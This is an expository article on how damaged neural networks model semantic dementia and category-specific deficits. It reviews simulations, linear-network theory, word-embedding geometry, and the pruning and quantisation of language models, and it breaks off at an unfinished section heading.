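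McClelland, Rogers and colleagues (2009), in a book chapter also titled *Semantic Cognition*, show that frequency can strongly affect which name a network produces. They trained a related network on five four-legged animals, with the dog appearing ten times as often as each of the others. Partway through training, before the network could tell these animals apart, it tended to call all of them "dog", the answer most likely to be right, because it was correct in 10 out of 14 cases. A damaged network that has lost the differences between animals would probably also favour the most common name. Training the network equally often on broad and specific names would show how much of the original result came from frequency.

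A patient who calls a swan a bird once knew both names, but the network never learned "bird" as a name for the swan. When it gives that answer, it is confusing the swan with the three birds that do have that name. Household objects had no broad name at all, so the network could not make this kind of error on 8 of the 28 objects in the naming test.

The threshold of 0.5 also affects the mix of errors. Raising it turns some wrong names into omissions. There is no obvious way to work out the right value from the patients, who may also differ in how willing they are to guess.

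The simulated sorting test does not depend on the threshold, because the researchers checked which category unit was most active. The network sorted better into broad categories than into finer ones at every level of damage, as the patients did. But the broad sort had two possible answers, while the finer one had five, by Guest and Cooper's count, so guessing favoured the broad sort even more than it did for the patients.

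The best evidence from the simulations comes from the word–picture matching test, which rules out guessing and word frequency as explanations, as it did for the patients. The researchers gave the damaged network a name and then two pictures, and treated the picture whose semantic pattern was closer to the name's as its choice. With 20% of its connections removed, the network did worst when the wrong picture came from the same category as the right one, better when it came from another category in the same domain, and best when it came from the other domain.

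### Rebuilding the network

Guest and Cooper originally wanted to extend the network to other disorders, so they first rebuilt it from the published description. They generated new training items from the same templates and checked that the similarities among the items followed the original structure. The description did not fully specify the learning procedure, so they asked James McClelland, one of the original researchers, which kind of backpropagation the team had used. After 15,000 training cycles, the rebuilt network performed about as well as the original on all four kinds of test.

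They then removed connections in steps of 10%, up to 90%, and repeated the process 50 times. Within each run, the cuts accumulated, as damage does in a progressive disease.

| Performance after damage | Patients | 2004 network | 2012 rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names from the wrong domain | Rare | Rare | Most common error with 10–70% of connections removed |
| Sorting pictures into living and man-made | Mostly preserved | Mostly preserved | Falls to chance |
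| Properties wrongly added to drawings | More for animals | More for animals | More for man-made objects at most levels |
| Properties left out of drawings | Not more for man-made objects | More for man-made objects | More for man-made objects, except with severe damage |

The names from the wrong domain are the most serious discrepancy. If damage gradually moves an object away from its proper position, the network should confuse a horse with other animals long before it confuses it with a car. But the rebuilt network gave names from the wrong domain more often than it made any other kind of mistake, even with only 10% of its connections removed, so the heavier damage in the later steps can't be the reason. Changing the threshold did not bring the errors closer to those of patients, so the threshold wasn't the reason either.

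Guest and Cooper doubt that they made a mistake, because the undamaged network worked. This is only weak evidence, since two networks can give the same answers when intact and still respond differently to damage. Guest and Cooper also suggest that their learning procedure may have differed from the original, or that the results depend on a network's random starting weights or the order of the training items. If so, the specific-to-general pattern does not follow from the theory alone.

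The original study made 100 lesions at each severity, but all of them seem to have been made in the same trained network, so the results can't rule out an effect of the starting weights. Guest and Cooper recommend testing several separately trained networks, although their own results seem to come from just one.

In their rebuild, Guest and Cooper did not repeat the word–picture matching test on the damaged network or compare shared with distinctive properties in the drawings. Their results cast doubt on the original account of naming and sorting, but the original findings on matching and drawing, which are among the most relevant here, could still hold.

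In *Implementations are not specifications* (2014), Cooper and Guest argued that researchers should make their models freely available but not confuse a working program with a statement of the theory behind it. McClelland released code for the network. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (2020), Guest, Caso and Cooper used that code to examine an extension of the model from Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers's *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things* (2007). They trained 20 networks on each of two similar sets of items and found that the effects of cutting connections depended on which set they used. But they recorded only how often the networks named animals and man-made objects correctly, and did not analyse the wrong names. They also did not try to repeat all the simulations from 2004, so the disagreement about names from the wrong domain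 remains unresolved.

Their measurements do suggest one way such names could arise. In the trained networks, about 56% of the weights from the semantic layer to the visual and verbal units were negative. Random cuts therefore remove many connections that normally suppress wrong names, as well as connections that activate the right one. If enough of the suppressing connections are lost, a picture of an animal could activate the name of a tool, even if the semantic layer still has a pattern typical of animals.

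## Deleting units from a linear network, with and without retraining

The only way to find out what damage does to a network like the one Rogers and colleagues built is to run the simulation, which is one reason the disagreement with Guest and Cooper's rebuild is hard to resolve. A linear network is simple enough that the effect of damage can be worked out on paper, because its units only add up their weighted inputs, with no squashing function and no feedback.

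Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, calculated what a linear network learns about a hierarchy of concepts, and in what order. We can also use their results to work out which knowledge the network should keep when it loses hidden units. This depends on whether it is then retrained.

### Splitting a hierarchy into modes

The network has one input unit for each item, a hidden layer, and one output unit for each property. If *x* is the input, *W*₁ the weights into the hidden layer and *W*₂ the weights out of it, the output is

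*ŷ* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

One of Saxe and colleagues' examples uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The canary and the salmon can also move, and the oak and the rose have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

Singular value decomposition rewrites this table of items and properties as a sum of simpler parts, called modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items to the properties that go with it, and its singular value measures its strength. Here the first mode covers what the four items have in common, the second contrasts the animals with the plants, and the other two contrast the canary with the salmon and the oak with the rose.

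The strengths depend on how many properties the items share. The canary has three properties, of which it shares two with the salmon and one with each plant. In a regular hierarchy like this one, the square of a mode's singular value is an item's total similarity to its own category (including itself) minus its total similarity to the neighbouring category:

- all four items: 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7
- animals against plants: (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3
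- canary against salmon, or oak against rose: 3 − 2 = 1

The singular values are therefore √7, √3, 1 and 1, or about 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1. For the canary, the modes add up to the correct properties as follows (the oak–rose mode contributes nothing):

| Property | Common to all | Animals against plants | Canary against salmon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Moves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
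| Has roots | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flies | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Swims | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The network learns the strong modes first. If it starts with very small random weights, the strength *a* of each mode in the network grows at a rate proportional to *a*(*s* − *a*), where *s* is the mode's singular value. Growth is slow at first, then rapid, and stops when *a* reaches *s*. The time this takes is roughly

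*t* = (τ / *s*) ln(*s* / ε)

where τ sets the overall speed of learning and ε is the small starting strength. With ε at 0.0001, the common mode takes 3.8 units of time, the animal–plant mode 5.6 and the two finest modes 9.2. In between, the network already separates animals from plants but treats the canary and the salmon as the same thing, which half flies and half swims. A network without a hidden layer learns all the modes at about the same time, so the order comes from having two layers of weights that strengthen each other.

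Broader distinctions are usually stronger in the training data, but not always, and strength is what matters. Saxe and colleagues show that an intermediate level can be stronger than the level above it if its categories have opposite properties, so that the similarity between them is negative. The subtraction in the formula then becomes an addition, and a network trained on such items would learn "bird" against "fish" before "animal" against "plant". The fruits in Rogers and colleagues' network are another exception.

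### What should happen when hidden units are lost

A linear network with *k* hidden units can represent at most *k* modes. Saxe and colleagues prove that the network with the smallest total error keeps the *k* strongest. Its remaining squared error is the sum of the squared singular values of the modes it drops.

With two hidden units, the best network for the four items keeps the common mode and the animal–plant mode, and its squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. Keeping the canary–salmon mode instead of the animal–plant mode would give an error of 3 + 1 = 4. The first two columns of numbers in the table give the best network's answer for the canary, which is also its answer for the salmon. In that answer, the item grows and moves, has no roots, and has "flies" and "swims" at 0.5 each. The network still separates animals from plants completely but can't distinguish a canary from a salmon. It also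 gives each animal some of the other's distinctive property, a little like the patient who drew a duck with four legs.

Retraining can therefore hide the effects of deleting many units. A network that starts with 16 hidden units, as one of Saxe and colleagues' did, could lose any 12 and still have enough to represent all four modes. With fewer than four units, it can no longer represent them all, and the finest distinctions are lost first. However, the proof identifies the best possible network and doesn't guarantee that a given amount of retraining will reach it. The formula for learning times doesn't guarantee this either, because it applies to networks that start with almost no knowledge.

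Training spreads each mode over all the hidden units, so no single unit holds "animal" or "canary". If each unit has a one in two chance of being deleted and the network isn't retrained, every mode shrinks to half its strength on average. The canary's outputs for "moves" and "flies" both fall from 1 to about 0.5. Cutting connections at random instead of deleting whole units also shrinks every mode by the same proportion on average. Shrinkage alone gives no reason for specific knowledge to be lost first, and it doesn't make the network's output for the canary more like a salmon's than a canary's.

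Deletion also mixes the modes, an effect the average leaves out. In the intact network, the hidden units' contributions cancel so that the common mode has no influence on the outputs that separate a canary from a salmon. When some units are deleted, the contributions no longer cancel completely, and part of one mode leaks into another. The leak between any two modes is the same size in both directions, but it does more harm to the weaker mode. Relative to the strength of the mode it disturbs, the leak from the common mode into the canary–salmon mode is √7 (about 2.6) times as large as the leak the other way. Fine distinctions should therefore suffer somewhat more even without retraining. The leaks shrink as the number of hidden units increases.

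### The retraining experiment

Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, tested what difference retraining makes. They trained a linear network to give the properties of objects in a multi-level hierarchy, then deleted its hidden units one by one until none remained. They ran this both without retraining and with 200 epochs (passes through the training items) of retraining after every deletion. They repeated the experiment with a hidden layer of ReLU units, which set any negative activation to zero.

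The output units were linear in every version. Rogers and colleagues had counted a property as present only if its unit passed a threshold, which can make a gradual decline look like a sudden loss. Jarvis and colleagues instead used the raw output as a measure of the network's confidence.

The researchers report errors for level 1, the broadest level of the hierarchy, and level 4, which has the finest properties. They express each error as a percentage of a naive model's error so that the two levels can be compared.

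| Hidden units | Retraining after each deletion | Error at level 1 (broad) | Error at level 4 (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 58.25% | 79.88% |
| Linear | 200 epochs | 0.0% | 62.50% |
| ReLU | None | 51.50% | 84.50% |
| ReLU | 200 epochs | 2.75% | 62.50% |

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that a network with linear outputs loses specific knowledge before general knowledge only if it is retrained after units are deleted. Without retraining, it loses all levels of knowledge at once. They suggest that the specific-first pattern in semantic dementia comes from the brain's attempts to relearn what it has lost, rather than from the loss of brain cells.

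Their own figures don't fully support this. Without retraining, the error was 22 percentage points higher at the fine level than at the broad level in the linear network, and 33 points higher in the ReLU network. With retraining, the gap widened to about 60 points in both. Retraining didn't destroy the fine knowledge, because it reduced the error at the fine level too. Deletion damaged both levels, and retraining then repaired almost all of the damage at the broad level but only a little at the fine level.

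"All at once" could still be right about when the losses begin. Without retraining, both levels may start to decline with the first deletion, the fine level faster. With retraining, the broad level should stay intact until very few units are left. The calculations above suggest this difference, but one figure per level can't show when a decline began, and the paper doesn't say how many units the researchers had deleted when they measured these errors. The safest conclusion is that retraining makes the order much clearer in this kind of network, not that the order depends on it.

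Jarvis and colleagues also retrained the network while showing it half of the objects twice as often as the others. The network lost the properties of the less frequent objects sooner and replaced them with properties of the more frequent ones. The patient JL made a similar mistake when he called an elephant a horse. Retraining on unevenly distributed data can therefore favour knowledge about frequent objects as well as broad knowledge.

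Retraining that stops too early can remove weak modes even from a network with plenty of hidden units. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) trained a series of networks, each briefly, on the previous network's outputs. The weaker modes faded over the generations while the stronger ones stayed intact, even though the networks were undamaged. Networks without a hidden layer lost all their modes together. In the deletion experiment, 200 epochs of retraining may likewise have been too few to restore every fine distinction that the remaining units could represent.

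### Does the pattern need retraining outside linear networks?

Networks with nonlinear units can show the pattern without any retraining, as Rogers and colleagues' network did on several tests. Tuladhar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Neurodegeneration in silico With Deep Learning*, found something similar in 25 much larger networks trained to recognise photographs. The photographs belonged to 100 classes, such as roses, which formed 20 broader groups, such as flowers, but the training labels gave only the classes. The researchers cut connections at random, 0.1% at a time, and compared the networks' internal activity with its original state. The differences between groups were better preserved than those between individual objects.

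The networks' answers are less convincing. Before the damage, about 39% of the wrong answers named something from the right group. This share held steady until 1.3% of the connections were lost, after which the errors became more random. Accuracy at naming the class did not fall to chance until 30% of the connections were lost. Between those two points, the networks could still name some objects, but their mistakes fell within the right group less often.

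These networks declined far faster than patients do, but retraining slows the decline. Moore, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of neuroplasticity in a CNN-based in-silico model of neurodegeneration*, cut 20% of the connections in a similar network, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. Three epochs of retraining brought it back to 92.4%, so a network that appears to have lost nearly everything can recover with a little training. When they removed 96.5% of the connections in stages and retrained the network at each stage, it still recovered to 77.6%. They did not compare broad with narrow categories, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining also changes the order of loss.

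Patients probably don't relearn enough for retraining to explain their symptoms. *(What) can patients with semantic dementia learn?* (2024), a review of treatment studies, reports that patients can relearn words and concepts with regular, prolonged practice but tend to lose them when practice stops. They often can't apply what they relearn to other examples of the same object. Retraining the linear network does almost the reverse, because it first restores what many items share. Everyday experience may work differently from practice with a set of pictures, but the review gives little reason to think that relearning is the main cause of the patients' pattern of symptoms. Saxe and colleagues themselves list dementia in damaged networks among the phenomena that need nonlinear processing.

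The kind of damage could matter too. Jarvis and colleagues deleted whole units, while Rogers and colleagues cut individual connections. Guest and colleagues found that the type of damage affected the symptoms in only one of the two models they studied, so a result from one kind of damage may not carry over to another.

The linear network suggests that retraining a language model after pruning should protect broad knowledge more than narrow knowledge, if language models also represent broad distinctions more strongly than fine ones.

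### A coarse-to-fine order in word embeddings

There is some evidence for that assumption. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, began with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the words that appear near it in text. For two words *i* and *j*, the method depends on how often they occur near each other compared with how often they would by chance:

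*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

*P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are the probabilities of each word. *M* is zero when the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and it can't exceed 2.

In Wikipedia articles, *M* was higher on average for words that are close together in WordNet, a database that links words to broader ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". It fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words:

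*M* ≈ 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × number of steps)

Nava and Wyart then assumed that *M* depends only on this distance and decreases with it. They broke the table of *M* values into eigenvectors, which play the same role as the modes of the linear network, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures its strength. They proved that in a regular tree, where every word has two narrower words below it, the strongest eigenvector doesn't separate the branches. Among the leading eigenvectors that do, those for broad branches are at least as strong as those for finer ones. For a tree of seven words (organism, animal, plant, bird, fish, flower and tree), the fitted formula gives the contrast between animals and plants a strength of about 2.7 and the contrast between birds and fish 1.8.

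This resembles Saxe and colleagues' result, but the training data are different. The order comes from which words people use near one another, so nobody has to give the method a list of properties or tell it that a bird is an animal.

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled many 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the predicted eigenvectors with those of actual embeddings. The predictions matched word2vec embeddings much better than they matched embeddings with the words shuffled. They also matched the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. The model compares each token's unembedding vector with the final activations to score how likely that token is to come next. In middle-layer activations from Gemma and a small Llama model, the match was much weaker but still better than chance.

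Park and colleagues had found that the direction separating "bird" from other animals in a model's representation is nearly at right angles to the direction for "animal". They explained this arrangement as useful because it lets a model change "bird" to "fish" without changing whether it is talking about an animal. Nava and Wyart got almost the same arrangement from embeddings built from the co-occurrence formula alone, so a language model doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchies to end up with this geometry. But Nava and Wyart didn't train models on text with altered co-occurrence, so their results show that word statistics are enough to explain the geometry without establishing that they cause it in Gemma.

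The theory makes different predictions for different kinds of damage. An embedding with fewer dimensions keeps only the strongest eigenvectors. Damage that removes the weakest directions, as some methods of simplifying weight matrices do, should therefore erase the contrast between "bird" and "fish" before the contrast between "animal" and "plant". Random noise of equal size in every direction should also blur the finer contrast first, but the effect could be modest because the finer contrast is only about a third weaker than the broad one in the seven-word tree. Deleting dimensions at random without retraining should shrink both contrasts by the same proportion on average, as it does in the linear network.

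Nava and Wyart did not test any of these predictions by damaging a model. Their theory doesn't cover how transformers learn, and it covers only the names of categories, not properties such as the robin's red breast. They also left out ambiguous words, which a language model has to interpret from context. Most pruning and editing changes weights inside the layers, and the predicted order was hardest to find in the middle layers.

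## Patients and networks that lose one category more than another

Semantic dementia usually affects knowledge of animals and of man-made objects about equally. Some people with other kinds of brain damage can explain what an umbrella is for but have little idea what a duck is. "Duck" and "umbrella" are about equally specific, so this loss depends on the category of the knowledge rather than how specific it is. Psychologists call it a category-specific deficit, and many have drawn conclusions from it about how the brain organises knowledge. Such conclusions can easily be wrong, because two kinds of damage to the same part of the same network can produce opposite deficits.

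### Losing living things, or losing objects

*Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (Warrington and Shallice, 1984) describes four people recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that had damaged both temporal lobes of the brain. All four had severe amnesia and seemed to have more trouble with living things and food than with objects. Two of them, a 23-year-old student, J.B.R., and a 48-year-old naval officer, S.B.Y., still spoke fluently enough to define words.

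The researchers showed these two men 48 pictures of animals and plants and 48 of objects, whose names did not differ significantly in frequency. J.B.R. identified 90% of the objects but only 6% of the living things. S.B.Y. identified 75% of the objects and none of the living things. Both men then heard the same 96 names and tried to define them. A definition had to convey the core idea to count as correct. The researchers recorded separately whether the men gave the broad category, which was not enough on its own.

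| Spoken names | Living things: identified | Living things: broad category right | Objects: identified | Objects: broad category right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.B.R. | 8% | 90% | 79% | 94% |
| S.B.Y. | 0% | 75% | 52% | 85% |

J.B.R. defined a daffodil only as a plant, and S.B.Y. defined a duck only as an animal, so both men also seemed to lose specific knowledge of living things before general knowledge. But broad answers are easier to guess, and J.B.R.'s broad knowledge was impaired too. When he defined the names of 40 other living things, he gave the right broad category for 50% at the first attempt and 63% at the second, compared with 93% for objects both times.

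Familiarity doesn't explain the difference between categories. Healthy people rated foods as more familiar than other things with equally common names, yet J.B.R. identified only 20% of pictured foods. He could also mime a suitable action for only 20% of foods, compared with 65% of objects, so his trouble with foods wasn't just difficulty describing them. The other two patients could not define words, so they matched spoken words to one of five pictures. One of them, K.B., was correct for 45% of animals, 55% of foods and 85% of objects, where guessing would give 20%.

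Some stroke patients have the opposite problem. In 1983 Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy described a woman, V.E.R., who understood the names of foods, animals and plants better than those of objects. *Categories of knowledge* (Warrington and McCarthy, 1987) reports a similar pattern in another patient, Y.O.T., whose stroke had left her with a severe language disorder. If living things were just harder for everyone, these patients should not do better on them. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite deficits a double dissociation and often take it as evidence that the brain handles the two kinds of knowledge separately.

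### Three explanations

Warrington and Shallice suggested that the brain separates sensory knowledge (how things look, feel and taste) from functional knowledge (what they are for). People tell a lion, a tiger and a leopard apart by their coats, and chalk, a crayon and a pencil largely by what they write on. Damage to sensory knowledge should therefore mainly affect knowledge of living things, and damage to functional knowledge should mainly affect knowledge of objects. In 1991 Martha Farah and James McClelland developed this idea in a computational model that divided knowledge by type, not by category, and could still show a category-specific deficit.

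J.B.R.'s definitions of words from 26 categories partly fit this explanation. He averaged over 80% on his ten best categories and under 10% on his ten worst. He did badly on some nonliving categories, such as cloths and precious stones, that people distinguish mainly by appearance and feel. But he could define only 2 of 12 musical instruments, compared with 10 of 12 body parts.

*When living things and other 'sensory quality' categories behave in the same fashion* (2001) tested the sensory explanation on five people with probable herpes encephalitis. Each person's performance on liquids, materials and edible substances closely matched their performance on living things, as the explanation predicts. But only one of the five had a marked deficit for living things, so most of the support comes from that patient.

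Some deficits seem too narrow to be explained by a simple division between sensory and functional knowledge. *Category-specific naming deficit following cerebral infarction* describes a stroke patient who could not name fruits and vegetables. A general loss of sensory knowledge should have impaired the patient's ability to name animals too.

Alfonso Caramazza and his colleagues proposed instead that evolution gave the brain separate systems for certain categories, such as living things. This could explain narrow deficits, but not why J.B.R. lost precious stones and musical instruments along with flowers and fruit. In a published exchange with Mahon and Caramazza (2003), critics objected that the account was too flexible for any evidence to count against it. They also doubted that any existing theory, including their own, could explain all the facts.

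The remaining explanation, which Lorraine Tyler and her colleagues argued for in 2000, is that category-specific deficits come from how properties occur together. It requires neither separate stores nor evolved systems. Most things with eyes can also see, so each of these properties helps a person or a network retrieve the other. Other properties give less help in retrieving a tiger's stripes. Living things also share more properties with one another than objects do.

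Tyler and her colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that learned 16 items. Guest and colleagues rebuilt the network and found that it also showed a form of specific-to-general loss. With mild damage, its errors stayed within a narrow category, like calling a robin an eagle. With more damage, it also made broader errors, like calling a robin a dog. At mild and moderate levels of damage, the network lost animals' distinctive properties before their shared ones, but with severe damage the order reversed.

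When Guest and colleagues cut every connection in the rebuilt network, it gave the same answer to every input, and the answer was a living thing. Only the bias weights remained, which set how readily each unit activates regardless of input, and these reflected how common each property had been in training. A test limited to robins and other living things would have shown the broad category perfectly preserved, even though the network no longer responded to its input.

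### One network for two diseases

Encephalitis and semantic dementia both damage the front of the temporal lobes, yet they affect categories differently. In 2007 Lambon Ralph and colleagues asked whether the type of damage could explain the difference. They compared seven patients with each disease, choosing them so that the two groups did about equally well at matching words to pictures.

The patients then named pairs of animals and man-made objects that the researchers had matched for familiarity, word frequency and other properties. The encephalitis patients named 61% of the animals and 83% of the objects, and six of the seven did significantly worse with animals. None of the four patients with semantic dementia who took this test did significantly worse with animals, and one did significantly worse with objects.

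To explain the difference, the researchers trained a version of the network that Rogers and colleagues had built for semantic dementia. It learned 30 living things and 30 man-made objects, each set divided into six groups of five. The groups of living things resembled one another, as birds resemble dogs, while the groups of objects had little in common. Unlike the earlier network, it learned a basic-level name and a broad name for every item, and a narrower name for some.

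The researchers simulated semantic dementia by randomly cutting connections to, from and within the semantic layer. To simulate encephalitis, they kept all of these connections but added a random positive or negative amount to each one's weight. For each patient, they used the amount of damage that best reproduced the patient's score on word–picture matching, so that one kind of damage would not look worse just because there was more of it.

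Cutting connections impaired the naming of animals and objects equally. Disturbing the weights impaired the naming of animals more than objects, and the difference was about as large as in the patients.

Lambon Ralph and colleagues explained this as a difference between dimming and distorting signals. Cutting connections mainly dims the signals that pass through the semantic layer, which harms both categories in different ways. A weak signal from a picture of a fox can still reach the large region that all animals share, but may then settle on "dog". A weak signal from a picture of an object may not get close enough to any name, so the network gives none. Disturbing the weights leaves the signals strong but distorts them, which harms animals more because they lie closer together.

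The researchers had chosen to disturb the weights because they expected it to harm animals more, so that result alone is weak evidence. They therefore tested three further predictions against the patients:

- At the same level of comprehension, patients with semantic dementia should produce fewer names. They did, although the researchers' existing data already showed this.
- Encephalitis patients should more often give the name of something similar, while patients with semantic dementia should more often give a broad name or none. This also held, but in a comparison of only four patients from each group.
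- The encephalitis patients' advantage for objects should shrink when they have to give narrow names such as "kingfisher" or "Rolls-Royce", because makes of car resemble one another as closely as kinds of bird do.

The test of narrow names is the most informative about specific-to-general loss. The encephalitis patients named 28% of the animals and 34% of the objects, and the difference was not significant. With only 14 pictures in each category and such low scores, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. But one patient named exactly half of each, showing no difference even though his scores were high enough to reveal one.

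Lambon Ralph and colleagues concluded that these patients have trouble telling similar things apart, not a true category-specific deficit, and that at the basic level animals are more similar to one another than objects are. Rogers and colleagues explained the loss of "robin" before "animal" in nearly the same way. If both groups are right, comparing "duck" with "umbrella" and comparing "robin" with "animal" both partly measure how similar a thing is to the things it is most easily confused with.

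### Four kinds of damage and two sets of items

Researchers had often treated the choice of damage as a technical detail, and some early studies found that cutting connections, deleting units and disturbing weights had much the same effect. Guest and colleagues tested whether this holds for the 2007 network. They used two sets of 48 items, one that McClelland had released with the network's code and one that they generated from the template Rogers and colleagues had published in 2004. The 2007 study used a different set of 60 items, so these were not exact replications, but in both 48-item sets animals resembled one another more closely than objects did.

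They damaged each trained network in four ways: cutting connections, disturbing weights, removing units from the semantic layer, and shrinking all weights by the same proportion. They applied each type of damage at about 20 severities, ten times per severity.

| Type of damage | McClelland's items | Items from the 2004 template |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | No reliable difference | Objects worse |
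| Disturbing weights | Animals worse | Animals worse, by less |
| Removing semantic units | Animals slightly worse | Objects slightly worse |
| Shrinking all weights | Animals slightly worse | Objects slightly worse |

The replication succeeded with McClelland's items. Cutting connections harmed both categories equally, and disturbing the weights harmed animals more. With the template's items, cutting connections harmed objects more, which matches the stroke patients but not semantic dementia. The researchers then generated 19 more sets from the template to check that the first was not unusual. The results for cutting connections and disturbing weights generally held, but those for the other two kinds of damage varied too much between sets to be reliable.

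These results don't fit the explanation based on dimming. Random cuts remove about as much suppression as activation, so they don't simply weaken the signals. Shrinking all the weights is a more obvious way to dim a network, and according to the theory it should have affected both categories equally, but it harmed animals more with one set of items and objects more with the other. The spacing of the items can't explain the reversal either, because in both sets the networks represented animals slightly closer together than objects, by almost the same margin.

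### Why the number of properties matters

The two sets also differed in a way Lambon Ralph and colleagues had not discussed. Each animal had about 42 properties in McClelland's set but 36 in the template's, while objects had about 25 in both. Guest and colleagues made further sets of items to find out whether this difference mattered.

In one set, the researchers shuffled each item's properties, so that animals no longer resembled one another but still had more properties than objects. Cutting connections now harmed objects more, and disturbing weights harmed both categories about equally. In another set, only objects resembled one another, and the researchers tried to give all categories a similar number of properties. Both kinds of damage harmed objects more. They concluded that similarity makes items easier to lose however the network is damaged, while the number of properties determines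 how much the kind of damage matters. The second set isolates the effect of similarity less well than they suggest, because their published figures imply that animals still had about 32 properties each and objects only 26.

A simplified calculation shows why extra properties might protect against cuts but not against disturbed weights. Suppose a unit in the semantic layer needs a total input of 12. For an animal, it gets this from 36 active properties with weights of 1/3 each, and for an object from 16 active properties with weights of 3/4 each. If every connection has a one in four chance of being cut, both inputs fall to 9 on average. The variation around that average is

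standard deviation = 12 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of active properties. This gives 0.87 for the animal and 1.30 for the object, so the object's input is less predictable. If the damage instead adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √*n*, which is 0.6 for the animal and 0.4 for the object. Many weak connections make any one cut less important, but they also provide more places for noise to enter. The calculation predicts more harm to animals from noise than the shuffled set showed, so it is at best part of the explanation.

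The number of properties alone can't explain why the two original sets gave different results. McClelland's animals had more properties than the template's, which should have made them more resistant to cuts, but they were less resistant. They also resembled one another more closely. When Guest and colleagues gave the template's animals extra shared properties, bringing each to about 45, cuts still harmed objects more. A set with about 40 properties per animal and stronger similarities reproduced the results from McClelland's items. The equal loss of animals and objects in the simulation of semantic dementia therefore depends on the animals' extra properties protecting them about as much as their similarity makes them vulnerable.

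The effect also doesn't require a network that settles into stable states. Guest and colleagues trained 300 networks without feedback connections on each of the two original training sets. With both sets, the networks retained knowledge of living things better than knowledge of objects after cuts, but worse after their weights were disturbed. Transformers could therefore in principle show the same sensitivity to the type of damage.

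But in some networks, different kinds of damage have similar effects. In the rebuilt version of Tyler and colleagues' network, cuts and noise had different effects only when the damage was extreme. Guest and colleagues damaged a network that had learned the steps for making tea and coffee, and four of five kinds of damage led to the same errors. The network most often left out steps when making coffee and added unwanted ones when making tea, probably because it confused the only two drinks it had learned to make.

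### Inferring organisation from damage

The networks trained on the template's items produced a double dissociation even though they had no separate stores for animals and objects. The researchers damaged the same connections in the same trained networks in two ways. Cutting connections harmed knowledge of objects more, while disturbing their weights harmed knowledge of animals more. A researcher who saw only the scores might well have concluded that each category had its own part of the network.

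The brain may still have separate systems for living things and objects. Patients who do worse with objects usually have damage further back in the left hemisphere than patients who do worse with living things, so the location of the damage may explain their deficits better than its type. Lambon Ralph's group has itself moved to an account in which encephalitis and semantic dementia affect different pathways and patients partly relearn what they have lost.

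Equal scores across categories after damage are also an unreliable guide to how a network organises knowledge. With McClelland's items, cutting connections gave equal scores for animals and objects, even though the networks represented the two quite differently. Disturbing the weights instead produced a large gap between the scores.

Pruning a language model loosely resembles cutting connections, and quantising it loosely resembles adding noise to its weights, since rounding changes each one slightly. But pruning methods don't choose weights at random, and rounding errors have a different distribution from the noise in these experiments. Still, if a pruned model loses facts about tools before facts about animals, a quantised copy could lose them in the opposite order. Researchers who want to infer how the model stores these facts should damage it in at least two ways, and check whether the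 categories differ in how much the model learned about each item and how similar the items are.

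## Pruned and quantised language models

Developers prune and quantise language models to make them cheaper to run, so damaged models are easy to find. Singh and colleagues counted over 200,000 builds on Hugging Face in one file format used mainly for quantised models. Researchers have compared how well compressed models keep facts versus skills, and rare facts versus common ones. The results conflict, partly because the answers are easier to guess on some tests than on others.

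### How pruning methods choose weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, but a weight's effect also depends on the activation it multiplies. A weight of 0.1 on an activation of 20 contributes 2 to the next unit, while a weight of 0.5 on an activation of 1 contributes 0.5. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight first, although it contributes four times as much.

Activation-aware methods take this into account. Wanda, a widely used one, runs a sample of text through the model and scores each weight by its size times the strength of its input:

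score = |*w*ᵢⱼ| × ‖*x*ᵢ‖

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from input *i* to unit *j*, and ‖*x*ᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations of input *i* over the sample. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. Another method, SparseGPT, also uses a text sample, but adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output close to the original.

The harm from pruning depends heavily on which weights are removed. Wu and colleagues pruned a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. The intact model had a perplexity of 7.1. Removing half of the weights in its attention and feed-forward layers raised this to 12.7 with Wanda and to 178 with magnitude pruning. Both methods removed the same number of weights, so the extra harm must come from the weights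 that magnitude pruning removed and Wanda kept, which are small weights with strong inputs.

The text sample could also affect which knowledge survives. Wu and colleagues used 32 passages of 512 tokens each, about 16,000 tokens of web text in total. A sample that small may never mention robins, so activation-aware pruning could remove weights that matter only for robins. If so, it would preserve common knowledge better than rare knowledge, regardless of how the model stores them.

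### Recalling a fact and reading it in the prompt

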